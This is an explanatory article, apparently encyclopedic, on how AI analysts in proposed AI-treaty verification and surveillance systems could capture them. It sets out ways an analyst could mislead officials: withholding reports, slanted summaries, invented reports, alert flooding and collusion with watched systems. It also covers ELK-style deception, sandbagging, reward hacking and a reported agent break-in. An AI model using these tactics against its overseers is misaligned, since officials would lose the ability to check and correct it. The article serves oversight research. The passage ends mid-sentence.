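# Capture of AI-run surveillance systems by the AI analysts inside them

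## What are AI-run surveillance systems, and what does it mean for their AI analysts to capture them?

In an AI-run surveillance system, AI models rather than people read most of the evidence and decide what reaches human officials. These models, called AI analysts, sort the evidence, judge it and write reports. They may watch other AI systems, the data centres that run those systems, or the companies that build them. The principal is the institution that the surveillance is run for and that acts on the reports, such as a national regulator or a treaty organisation.

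No global system of this kind exists. The idea comes mostly from the debate about how to prevent dangerous AI development. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a state that limits its own AI projects while others carry on may lose ground, so rival governments may refuse limits unless they can check that others keep them. Checking on that scale could produce more evidence than officials can read, and AI models could read it for them. The officials would then depend on those models for nearly everything they knew about the watched systems. The AI analysts have captured the system when their reports, or the enforcement based on them, serve the analysts' ends instead of the principal's.

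### From evidence to action

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched a complete surveillance system, from sensors to police response, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Everybody in his scenario wears a tag around the neck that carries cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads sound and video, and algorithms classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When they detect something suspicious, the system relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a human officer watches, listens and decides how to respond. The officer might question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom was concerned with individuals who might one day be able to destroy a city, not with AI developers, and he left open whether such surveillance would be desirable on balance. He thought it might soon become affordable.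 If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Surveillance of AI development would use different sensors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the options, including inspectors who count chips, cameras that show whether chips leave a building, registries of what each chip has been doing, measurements of power use, and interviews with staff.

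Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), and a data centre declares that its chips only answer chatbot queries. The chain then runs like this:

1. Meters and logs record the power draw of the chips and the traffic between them.
2. An AI analyst compares the logs with the declaration and sorts the record as routine or suspicious.
3. For a suspicious record, the analyst gathers related evidence and writes a report with a judgement and a degree of confidence.
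4. A human official reads the report and decides whether to drop the matter, ask for an explanation or order an inspection.
5. Inspectors enter the building, and if they confirm the violation the authority shuts down the run or penalises the operator.

Step 2 matters more than its place in the list suggests, because officials can ask for the logs behind a report they doubt only if they receive the report. In Bostrom's scenario, AI tools and human overseers watch the officers at the monitoring stations to guard against abuse, but he describes no similar check on the algorithms that choose which feeds the officers see.

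### Why people cannot read the evidence themselves

An investigation in 2026 shows how much text there can be to read. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word), and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. If every transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and about 32 working years for the set. METR's small team gave most of the reading to AI analysts and spent roughly $400,000 on them.

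That was one incident at one company. OpenAI's later review of its records for further breaches reportedly cost more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls it typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

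A smaller project shows how little can get through such a funnel. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that users of the social network X had posted. Pre-screening, scoring and removing duplicates reduced these to 698 incidents, about 0.4 per cent of the intake. That figure doesn't show how many incidents, if any, the early stages wrongly discarded.

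Imagine an agency that enforces a treaty on AI development and uses AI analysts to screen 10 million computing records a day. Its 100 human reviewers each read 20 records a day, for a total of 2,000, or 0.02 per cent. Reading everything would take 500,000 reviewers. The agency's staff know about the other 9,998,000 records only what the AI analysts report, which on most days will be that they found nothing.

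### Misses, false alarms and base rates

The 2,000 places in the human queue are scarce, and three quantities govern how well the agency uses them.

The base rate is the share of all records that contain a real violation. If 10 of the day's 10 million records contain one, the base rate is one in a million. Bostrom uses a similar figure when he supposes that more than one person in a million might attempt mass destruction regardless of the punishment.

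The miss rate is the share of real violations that produce no report. If the analysts report 8 of 10 real violations, the miss rate is 20 per cent.

A false alarm is a report about a record in which nothing is wrong, and when violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct reports. Hall and Thompson tested several models as auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. With a threshold that let the auditors wrongly flag 5 per cent of the innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging (hiding one's real abilities). At the illustrative agency, the same 5 per cent would mean 500,000 false alarms a day, or 250 days' work for the reviewers, alongside 8 correct reports of real violations. The transcripts came from software and research tasks,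 so the figures don't predict how well auditors would do on data-centre logs, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare violation.

Even a very harsh principal could not accept a wrongful accusation rate of 5 per cent. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, that allows only one wrongful accusation per 10,000 people, which is one five-hundredth of the 5 per cent rate.

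The agency could raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more violations. It could also have the flagged cases ranked and send the top 2,000 to people. But no human can rank half a million cases a day, so the AI analysts would have to do the ranking too. They would then decide both what counts as suspicious and which suspicious cases people see.

### What capture means

Economists and political scientists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. When AI analysts capture a surveillance system, it serves the analysts themselves (or whatever they are pursuing) at the principal's expense. Capture can take three forms.

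The simplest form of capture is a false or withheld report. For example, the AI analyst recognises that a data centre is carrying out a forbidden training run, but files the record as routine or reports that the run is harmless.

Another form is collusion, in which the analyst cooperates with the AI systems it watches. The analyst might tell a watched system which patterns trigger a review, for instance, or overlook its violations in return for a favour. The visible result will often be withheld reports, but here two parties work to keep the evidence consistent, so an official who compares their accounts will find that they agree.

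Capture can also take the form of steered enforcement. Suppose two developers exceed the same limit by the same amount. The analyst puts one at the top of the queue for human review with a thorough file, and leaves the other at place 300,000. Every sentence in the file may be true, so an audit that checks only for false statements would miss the fault, which is in the choice of whom to report.

Capture is only one way such a system can fail. Scher and Thiergart write that AI-based verification will depend on whether the systems can be made "competent, trustworthy, and robust to adversaries", and each of these conditions can fail separately. An incompetent analyst makes honest errors, such as mistaking a training run for chatbot traffic because the two look alike in the power data. An analyst that isn't robust can be hacked by outsiders, as when a developer hides instructions in its own logs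 to rate them as harmless. Capture is a failure of trustworthiness, in which the analyst could have reported correctly but didn't because of its own goals. Human factions can capture surveillance too, and Bostrom warns of a world government controlled by a pernicious ideology or interest group, but that is an older problem with a separate literature.

METR made the same distinction about its own analysts. In the caveats that Hall and Thompson quote, METR warned that the AI analysts may have made errors nobody caught, and separately that its methods were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis". Another caveat was that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This looks like honest error, since nothing suggests that the model had anything to gain, but it still favours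 the watched system, much as collusion would.

The official will find it hard to tell the causes apart, because a missed violation looks the same whatever produced it, but the remedies differ. A better model should make fewer honest errors, and better security should stop more hacking. Making the analyst more capable would not help if it has the wrong goals, because it would pursue those goals more skilfully.

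### Misalignment and scheming

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. An analyst that tries to close as many cases as possible, when the agency wanted it to find violations, is misaligned even if it does so openly. A misaligned system is scheming if it deliberately appears trustworthy while it pursues hidden ends. The same analyst would be scheming if it wrote careful-looking summaries of files it had not opened so that nobody would question its pace.

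Researchers define scheming differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count any covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so they include coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files in order to finish a task. The instructions for human annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, require both a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and deliberate hiding, so deleting files to finish a task would probably not qualify. A claim about how often models scheme therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. The wider definition is more useful for an agency that relies on AI analysts, because a covertly skipped file is a missed violation whether or not the analyst wanted power.

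### Capture without scheming

Even concealment is more than capture requires. To see why, it helps to think of the agency's relation to its analysts as economists think of delegation in general. A principal wants something done; an agent does it, and usually knows more than the principal about how it went. A landlord who lives abroad and hires a manager for a block of flats sees the accounts and never the stairwell. If the manager's bonus depends on a low number of complaints, the landlord may get few complaints and a bad stairwell. (The economist's "agent" is anyone who acts for someone else, a wider notion than the AI agents that METR investigated.)

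Suppose the illustrative agency trains its analysts on feedback from the reviewers. An analyst loses a point each time a reviewer dismisses its alarm as false, but usually loses nothing when it misses a violation, since nobody finds out. Reporting nothing is therefore the safest policy. Scoring the analysts on plain accuracy would hardly help, because with 10 violations in 10 million records, an analyst that always answers "nothing found" is right 99.9999 per cent of the time. Training of this kind could produce analysts that rarely report violations, even if they have no plan, deceive no one and have no idea what their silence is for.

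One can reasonably object that calling this capture stretches the word, because an analyst shaped by a bad scoring rule has no ends of its own to serve. The agency could fix this analyst by changing the rule, while a scheming analyst might adapt to the new rule and carry on. But the misses are not honest errors either. The analyst learned to pursue a high score, so its reports raise the score and leave the principal uninformed. A more capable model under the same rule would learn to stay silent faster.

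A working paper by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, summarised in Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (2026), gives some theoretical support to the worry about rewards. It models a provider that sets an AI agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. If the agent gets credit only for completing a task, and the task has no permitted solution, the agent may do better by making an unauthorised attempt than by stopping, because the worst outcome is losing a reward it would not have earned anyway. Giving credit for stopping or for disclosing the problem changes that incentive. More inspection deters some violations but gives agents that still commit them a stronger reason to hide what they did. These predictions rest on assumptions about incentives, not on measurements of deployed systems. If they hold, a principal that inspects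 a badly rewarded analyst more often without changing its rewards could teach it to hide its violations.

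## Who has proposed watching AI development with AI, and how much exists today?

The damage a captured analyst could do depends on its job, and proposals for such systems give it very different jobs. In Bostrom's scenario, AI screens everything that everybody does. In some proposals for treaties between rival states, an AI inspector inside one data centre reads files that no foreigner may see and reports only whether the operator has kept the rules.

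### Watching everybody

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful), and none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, or more exactly that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer badly for it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population,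 or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because others would rediscover the method. Nobody could remove all the glass and metal, and punishment would not deter people who don't care what happens to them. The remaining option is to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared, which is the purpose of the neck-worn tags and monitoring stations. In this scheme, the AI decides which of several billion feeds a human officer sees, and people decide everything after that.

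Bostrom also argues that it may be a mistake to wait for a clear danger before building the system. The system would take years to build, but a dangerous method could be used within days or hours of being published. One answer is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this makes "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, since a later government could switch the system on for its own purposes.

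Bostrom's argument applies only partly to AI development. It supports a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as blowing up a city. Training a more powerful AI model isn't condemned in that way, since large companies do it openly and governments encourage them. Bostrom does list AI among the technologies that states themselves might be tempted to use destructively, but he doubts that domestic surveillance is the remedy for dangers of that kind. He writes that better surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would worsen conflict between states. He wants global governance strong enough to impose inspections in those cases.

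An international AI agency could carry out such inspections, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. It would track the most advanced AI projects and press governments to shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit that companies admit voluntarily to a treaty body with its own powers. People could do its work at first. If a company later built a powerful AI system that looked safe, the agency and its member governments could use it to find dangerous projects elsewhere. In an emergency, they might use a system they didn't fully trust. The proposal doesn't specify exactly what the AI would do, so it also leaves open who would check its findings.

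### Watching a rival's AI projects

Rival states could also watch each other without any agency between them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals would start with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage (for example, spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs badly), then to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks et al. think this deterrence already exists by default, because data centres are hard to defend and AI companies are easy to spy on.

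The scheme depends on each state knowing what its rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect much of that knowledge to come from espionage, but the threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. In these inspections, an AI analyst would read code and commands inside the rival's facility and send out only a report or a verdict on compliance. Ideally, the verdict would reveal only whether the facility was creating a destabilising new model. Human inspectors would find it harder to protect the rival's secrets, because they might pick them up by accident or leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible".

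In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentator objects that states cannot observe each other well enough for the scheme to be stable. The objection has four parts:

- States would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, but progress can also come from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost considerably less than its American counterparts.
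- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect it and governments respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, do the work, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying is itself provocative, and a state that spies to monitor a rival can also steal the rival's methods.

False alarms and missed breakthroughs would both be dangerous. In the commentator's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistakes this for a bid for dominance, and attacks. A missed breakthrough could let one state become dominant before the other noticed.

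AI inspectors would partly address this objection. An AI analyst that read the code inside a laboratory could notice a new algorithm that a count of chips would miss, and it could read faster than people. But it would see only the sites that admitted it, not hidden ones. AI Frontiers also points out that a state cannot rely today on verification tools that don't yet exist. If they did exist, a false verdict from a captured inspector could lead to sabotage or a missile strike, or conceal the project that the scheme is meant to deter.

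### Inspectors that can keep a secret

One reason to use AI analysts is the volume of evidence. Another is secrecy, which matters more in the treaty proposals. The evidence that would show whether a state is cheating includes its most valuable models, its code and its customers' data, and no government wants a rival's experts to read them.

To test a foreign model properly, an evaluator may need to retrain it and run repeated experiments on it, which requires direct access to its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest an "evaluations bot", an AI system that two governments would build together and both trust. It would run the tests and release only a non-sensitive result. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of such systems as medium and put them one to four years away. They warned that models capable enough for some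 of the work may not be trustworthy, and that the models would first need to become harder to trick.

Scher and Thiergart also propose a narrower AI screener for models already in use. Country X writes a classifier, and country Y must run it on all of its model's inputs and outputs. The classifier may send back only "permitted" or "not permitted", and an isolated multinational committee could inspect the forbidden material more closely. Scher and Thiergart think this system could tolerate many misses, because a serious violation would probably take many queries and catching one would be enough. If a violator needs 100 queries and the classifier misses 90 per cent of forbidden ones, all 100 will get through only about once in 38,000 attempts. That figure assumes the misses are independent, but a classifier that protected this particular violator would miss all 100.

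*Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months at a time. One layer consists of security features inside the chips. Two more use equipment outside the chips, with taps to intercept the data passing between them and sensors to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if it were fully built.

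Much of the technical work in these layers is comparison. The operator declares what its chips did, and the verifier checks the declaration against intercepted data, or reruns part of the computation on trusted machines and compares the results. Ordinary software can make these comparisons. Detecting code or training data designed to fool such checks is harder, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists it among the unsolved problems. An AI auditor would be most useful for this task, but a human official would also find its judgement hard to check.

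The clearest division between fixed checks and AI judgement comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart also worked. It assumes two hostile governments, each with the best hackers in the world. One of them (the prover) owns the data centre, and the other (the verifier) wants to check it. The procedure works as follows:

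1. Simple devices on the network cables convert the traffic into hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints of the data without revealing them. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
3. The prover feeds those data into an isolated group of at least three computers inside its own data centre. The prover trusts one of the computers, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
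4. Each computer checks that the data match the hashes. It then reruns the AI computation to see whether it produces the recorded output.
5. Screening software examines the reconstructed work for violations. The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the isolated group unless they agree. If they find no problem, the verifier might learn only that the hashes it picked have passed.

AI analysts, which Cankaya calls inspector agents, appear only in the last step, and even there some rules don't need them. A simple program can check whether a model is on an approved list. Deciding whether a new model should go on the list takes judgement, as does deciding whether a model's outputs show a forbidden use, such as a covert influence campaign. Most of these judgements would fall to the agents, because Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day even if it samples sparsely,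 and wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible.

The three computers protect against a hacked or rigged machine, but much less against a captured analyst, because three untampered machines running the same model on the same data will reach the same false verdict. Cankaya leaves open which screening software the computers should run, and lists making inspector agents robust, including against instructions hidden in the evidence, as a research problem.

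Secrecy also takes away one of the principal's defences. An official who doubts an ordinary report can ask for the logs behind it, but if the AI inspector may send out only a verdict, the official has nothing else to examine. A treaty that let the official see more would expose the secrets the inspector was supposed to protect.

### What the AI decides in each proposal

| Proposal | What is watched | What the AI decides | Who checks the AI |
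|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: worn sensors | Everybody, all the time | Which feeds a human officer sees | Officers, but only for the feeds it flags |
| An international AI agency | The most advanced AI projects | Open; perhaps where to look for dangerous projects | Open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AI-assisted inspection | A rival state's AI facilities | Whether a facility is creating a destabilising model | They name nobody |
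| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: six layers | Large-scale use of AI chips | Possibly whether code or data are disguised; simpler software can do much of the rest | The other layers, which are largely independent |
| Scher and Thiergart: evaluations bot | A foreign state's AI models | How to run the tests and what result to release | Both governments, when they build it |
| Scher and Thiergart: traffic classifier | What goes into and out of a model | "Permitted" or "not permitted" | A multinational committee, for flagged material |
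| Cankaya: inspector agents | Random samples of a data centre's work | Whether the work served a forbidden purpose | Computers trusted by different parties, which must agree |

The checks in the last column are weakest when the AI finds nothing. Bostrom's officers and the multinational committee review only what the AI has flagged, so they would catch many of its false alarms but would not catch anything it missed.

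### Which proposals would work without AI analysts?

The surveillance system Bostrom describes would not work with human watchers alone. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, and the watchers would outnumber everyone else.

MAIM could work without AI monitoring, if its premises hold. States spied on each other's weapons programmes long before they had AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues present AI inspection as an addition that would make the standoff safer. Without it, MAIM would depend more on espionage, which the AI Frontiers commentator considers unreliable and provocative.

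Most of the treaty proposals have a part that people could run. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff could be ready in less than a year. These methods don't depend on new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be critical if the world needs verification soon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* agrees that whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and ready to use, but calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Human inspectors could also stand in for the evaluations bot if the states accepted the risk to their secrets.

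Cankaya's design would keep most of its functions without inspector agents, because the network devices, hashes, reruns and check against a list of approved models all follow fixed procedures. The system could still determine which model had run and what it had produced, but it could no longer judge at scale what the work was for. The loss is serious, since Cankaya considers covert use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch.

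A treaty's need for AI analysts therefore depends largely on what it forbids. People and simple programs can enforce a limit on the number of chips, and probably a ban on unapproved models. Enforcing a ban on using AI for fraud or for help with weapons requires reading what the models write and deciding what it means, which an AI would have to do at the scale of a large data centre. A principal that wants to rely less on AI analysts can choose rules that need less interpretation, but such rules may fit the danger badly, as the DeepSeek example suggests for limits on computing power.

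### What exists in late 2026

Automated analysis is already routine inside technology companies. Internet platforms have used software to moderate content for decades, and ChatGPT and Claude have filters, separate from the model itself, that look for prohibited material. The system closest to the treaty proposals is Clio, which the AI company Anthropic uses to study how customers use Claude. According to Cankaya, Clio analyses the meaning of conversations, passes only high-level summaries to human staff, and has caught coordinated misuse. Anthropic has deliberately not connected Clio's output to automatic enforcement, so an error in Clio cannot by itself get anyone punished, but it could still hide something from the staff who read the summaries. Companies also use AI to monitor AI agents at work, a practice that AISI calls typical, but the same company usually controls both the monitor and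 the agents.

AI inspectors for treaties exist only as early experiments. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a version of Claude read measurements of power, memory use and temperature from AI chips. It judged whether the chips were training a model or running one, estimated the model's size, and gave its confidence and the signals it had relied on. In another experiment, *Agentic Witnessing*, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". These projects show that AI models can take on the task, but not that they would do it honestly when a government was trying to fool them or when they preferred one answer themselves.

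The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to a model, including its source code. Examining a particular model is much more limited than continuous surveillance of the data centres where companies train them.

The main development between the United States and China is diplomatic. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on what they call super intelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

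In early November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to use their AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen but should have no illusions about their differences.

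Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue.

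None of these commitments amounts to verification. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, and a government can share its testing methods without letting anyone else test its models. The promise of human involvement covers military decisions but not the selection of evidence shown to the people who make them.

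## How could an AI analyst falsify or withhold reports?

Before an official sees a report, the AI analyst decides which evidence to collect, what to rank low, how to word the summary and what to withhold. It can mislead the official through any of these decisions, often without writing a false sentence.

### Where the analyst has discretion

An agency checking a data centre operator's claim that its chips only answer chatbot queries cannot measure everything in full detail, so somebody has to decide how often the meters take a reading and which buildings get extra sensors. The agency may leave this to the AI analyst, which can best identify where the evidence is thin. An analyst that favoured the site could then arrange for few measurements there. A later audit would find nothing missing from the files, because the other measurements were never taken.

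The analyst next chooses how to rank the records. The illustrative agency's reviewers read only the top 2,000 each day, so ranking a record 2,001st hides it from them as effectively as deleting it. The ranking is also easy to defend, since neighbouring records will usually look almost equally suspicious.

If a record reaches the top of the queue, the analyst summarises it. Suppose the power readings look like chatbot traffic for 20 hours a day and like a training run for the other four. The analyst could write that activity matched the declaration for more than 80 per cent of the day, or that the site showed four hours of unexplained activity every night. Both statements are accurate, but the second is much more likely to lead to an inspection.

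The analyst will probably settle minor cases itself, for example by asking the operator for an explanation and accepting it. But then it also decides which cases are minor, and a serious case it closes this way will look like efficient work in the agency's statistics.

Raw logs are expensive to store, so the agency will delete most of them and may keep only what the analyst marks as relevant. The analyst's choice of what to mark can therefore affect whether its other choices can be checked, because an auditor can recognise a bad ranking or a slanted summary only by comparing it with the original evidence.

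The agency could remove some of this discretion by setting the interval between readings and the date of deletion in advance. Writing fixed rules for ranking and summarising would be much harder, and those tasks are its main reasons for using AI analysts.

### Four ways to mislead, and the traces they leave

| Method | What the analyst does | What an auditor could find later |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Files a suspicious record as routine | The original record, if the agency kept it and somebody rereads it |
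| Misleading emphasis | Reports true facts in a way that makes the important one look minor | A gap between the report and the evidence, which may pass for a difference of judgement |
| Invention | Reports something that did not happen | A false statement that other records may contradict |
| Flooding | Sends so many trivial alerts that reviewers miss the serious one | A large backlog that contains the serious alert |

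Omission leaves the least evidence, since there is no report to check. Invention leaves the most, but the agency's own procedures are more likely to expose an invented threat than an invented reassurance. If the analyst reports a forbidden training run that never took place, inspectors will go to the site and find nothing. If it passes off a real run as something harmless, such as a hardware test, no inspectors will go.

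An AI analyst could bury real violations by flooding its reviewers with alerts. If it sent 500,000 alerts a day and the reviewers had time to read 2,000, they would see 0.4 per cent of them. If eight of each day's alerts correctly reported violations, and the reviewers couldn't tell from the order which ones these were, they would come across one about once a month. Flooding is easy to see but hard to punish, because the analyst would have reported every violation, and an honest but overcautious analyst would produce the same backlog. The obvious remedy is to tell the analyst to send fewer alerts, but that gives it more room to omit violations.

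### When the spy joins the spy hunt

Human institutions have had this problem too. Kim Philby had worked secretly for Soviet intelligence for about a decade when MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, put him in charge of its new anti-Soviet section in 1944. In September 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Istanbul, offered to name Soviet agents in Britain in return for money and asylum. He said one of them headed a section of British counter-intelligence, a description that fitted Philby.

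The offer reached Philby because his job was to handle such offers. He warned Moscow, arranged to take the case himself and delayed his trip to Istanbul. By the time he arrived, Soviet officials had taken Volkov home, and nobody in the West saw him again. Philby also drafted the report to MI6 explaining why the case had failed.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979 and continued, with breaks, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. In the late 1980s he worked on a review of past claims that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the bureau. He was in effect looking for himself, and he gave the review to the KGB. He also searched the FBI's case database for signs that the bureau suspected him. The database logged his searches, but nobody examined the logs until he was a suspect.

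Philby's and Hanssen's own services did not catch them through ordinary reports. The case against Philby became strong only in 1962, when an old acquaintance told British intelligence that he had tried to recruit her in the 1930s. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer before it bought Hanssen's KGB file from a former Russian intelligence officer and recognised Hanssen's voice on a recording.

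AI analysts differ from Philby and Hanssen in ways that could make betrayal harder or easier to detect. The two men worked for a foreign service, so witnesses and files could expose them, and most of their colleagues were loyal. A misaligned AI analyst may have no outside employer or accomplice, and an agency's AI analysts might all be copies of one model with the same faults. But an agency can test a model in ways that MI6 could never have tested Philby, such as running it on the same evidence a thousand times, changing one detail, or studying its internal workings. The two cases show that this kind of betrayal is possible, but they are famous because they are extraordinary, and they can't be used to estimate how often it happens among people, let alone AI systems.

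### Saying what people would believe

Philby knew that he was lying, but an AI analyst could mislead officials without any secret loyalty if its training had taught it to give answers that people would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem.

Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI operates its many locks, sensors and other devices in three steps:

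1. It predicts what the security camera will show if it takes a particular series of actions.
2. It estimates how people would rate that predicted video.
3. It carries out the actions whose video would get the best rating.

Many of these series are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. This is latent knowledge, which is information that a model uses but that does not appear in its output. The owner would like to ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get an answer based on that knowledge.

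The natural approach is to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the same internal calculations. People train it on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the model's conclusions into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

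The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, compares two worlds that look identical on camera. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds.

In a surveillance system, the meters and logs correspond to the camera, and the official corresponds to the owner. An analyst trained on cases that officials had settled might learn to detect violations, or it might equally learn to predict what officials would decide. Its reports would differ between the two only when a violation was too well disguised for officials to recognise, which is when they most need the analyst.

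More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent ones. But they don't want to rely on extra sensors, because a capable enough system may find plans that fool them all, and because they think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

Better training data has a similar problem. Someone could secretly operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then supply the true answers. But a reporter could pass that training by simulating a very careful observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would still not report a trick that relied on physics no human understood. If AI assistants taught people that physics, the reporter could simulate the better-informed people and would still not report tricks beyond what they had learned.

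### What feedback can and cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into mathematics. Let Y be the hidden fact, such as whether a training run took place, and let E be the evidence that the analyst has seen. An answer y is honest if the analyst considers no other answer more probable:

Pr(Y = y | E) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | E) for every possible answer y′

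The probabilities are the analyst's own, so an honest answer can be wrong. The trainer cannot see those probabilities and often cannot see Y, so it gives a point when the answer matches the trainer's own best guess.

Suppose an agency trains an analyst on 1,000 old cases and scores it against its officials' judgements, 20 of which were wrong in a predictable way. An analyst that always reported the truth would score 980, and one that predicted the officials' judgements would score 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator, their broader term for the human simulator.

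If the officials judged all 1,000 cases correctly, both analysts would score 1,000. The second theorem covers this situation, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable models may then produce the simulator.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not give the probability of a dishonest analyst, which could be small. It applies only to training that judges models by their behaviour, so it might not cover a method that examined their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its trainers divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, even defining an honest answer is hard.

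### Progress by 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards clearly understanding why it is hard. Nobody has published a general solution since. Researchers have mostly worked on easier versions of the problem, in which they know what the model is hiding.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to discover the secret. The most helpful technique was writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model finish it.

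Lie detectors would be more useful to an agency, because they could apply to any answer an analyst gave. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four:

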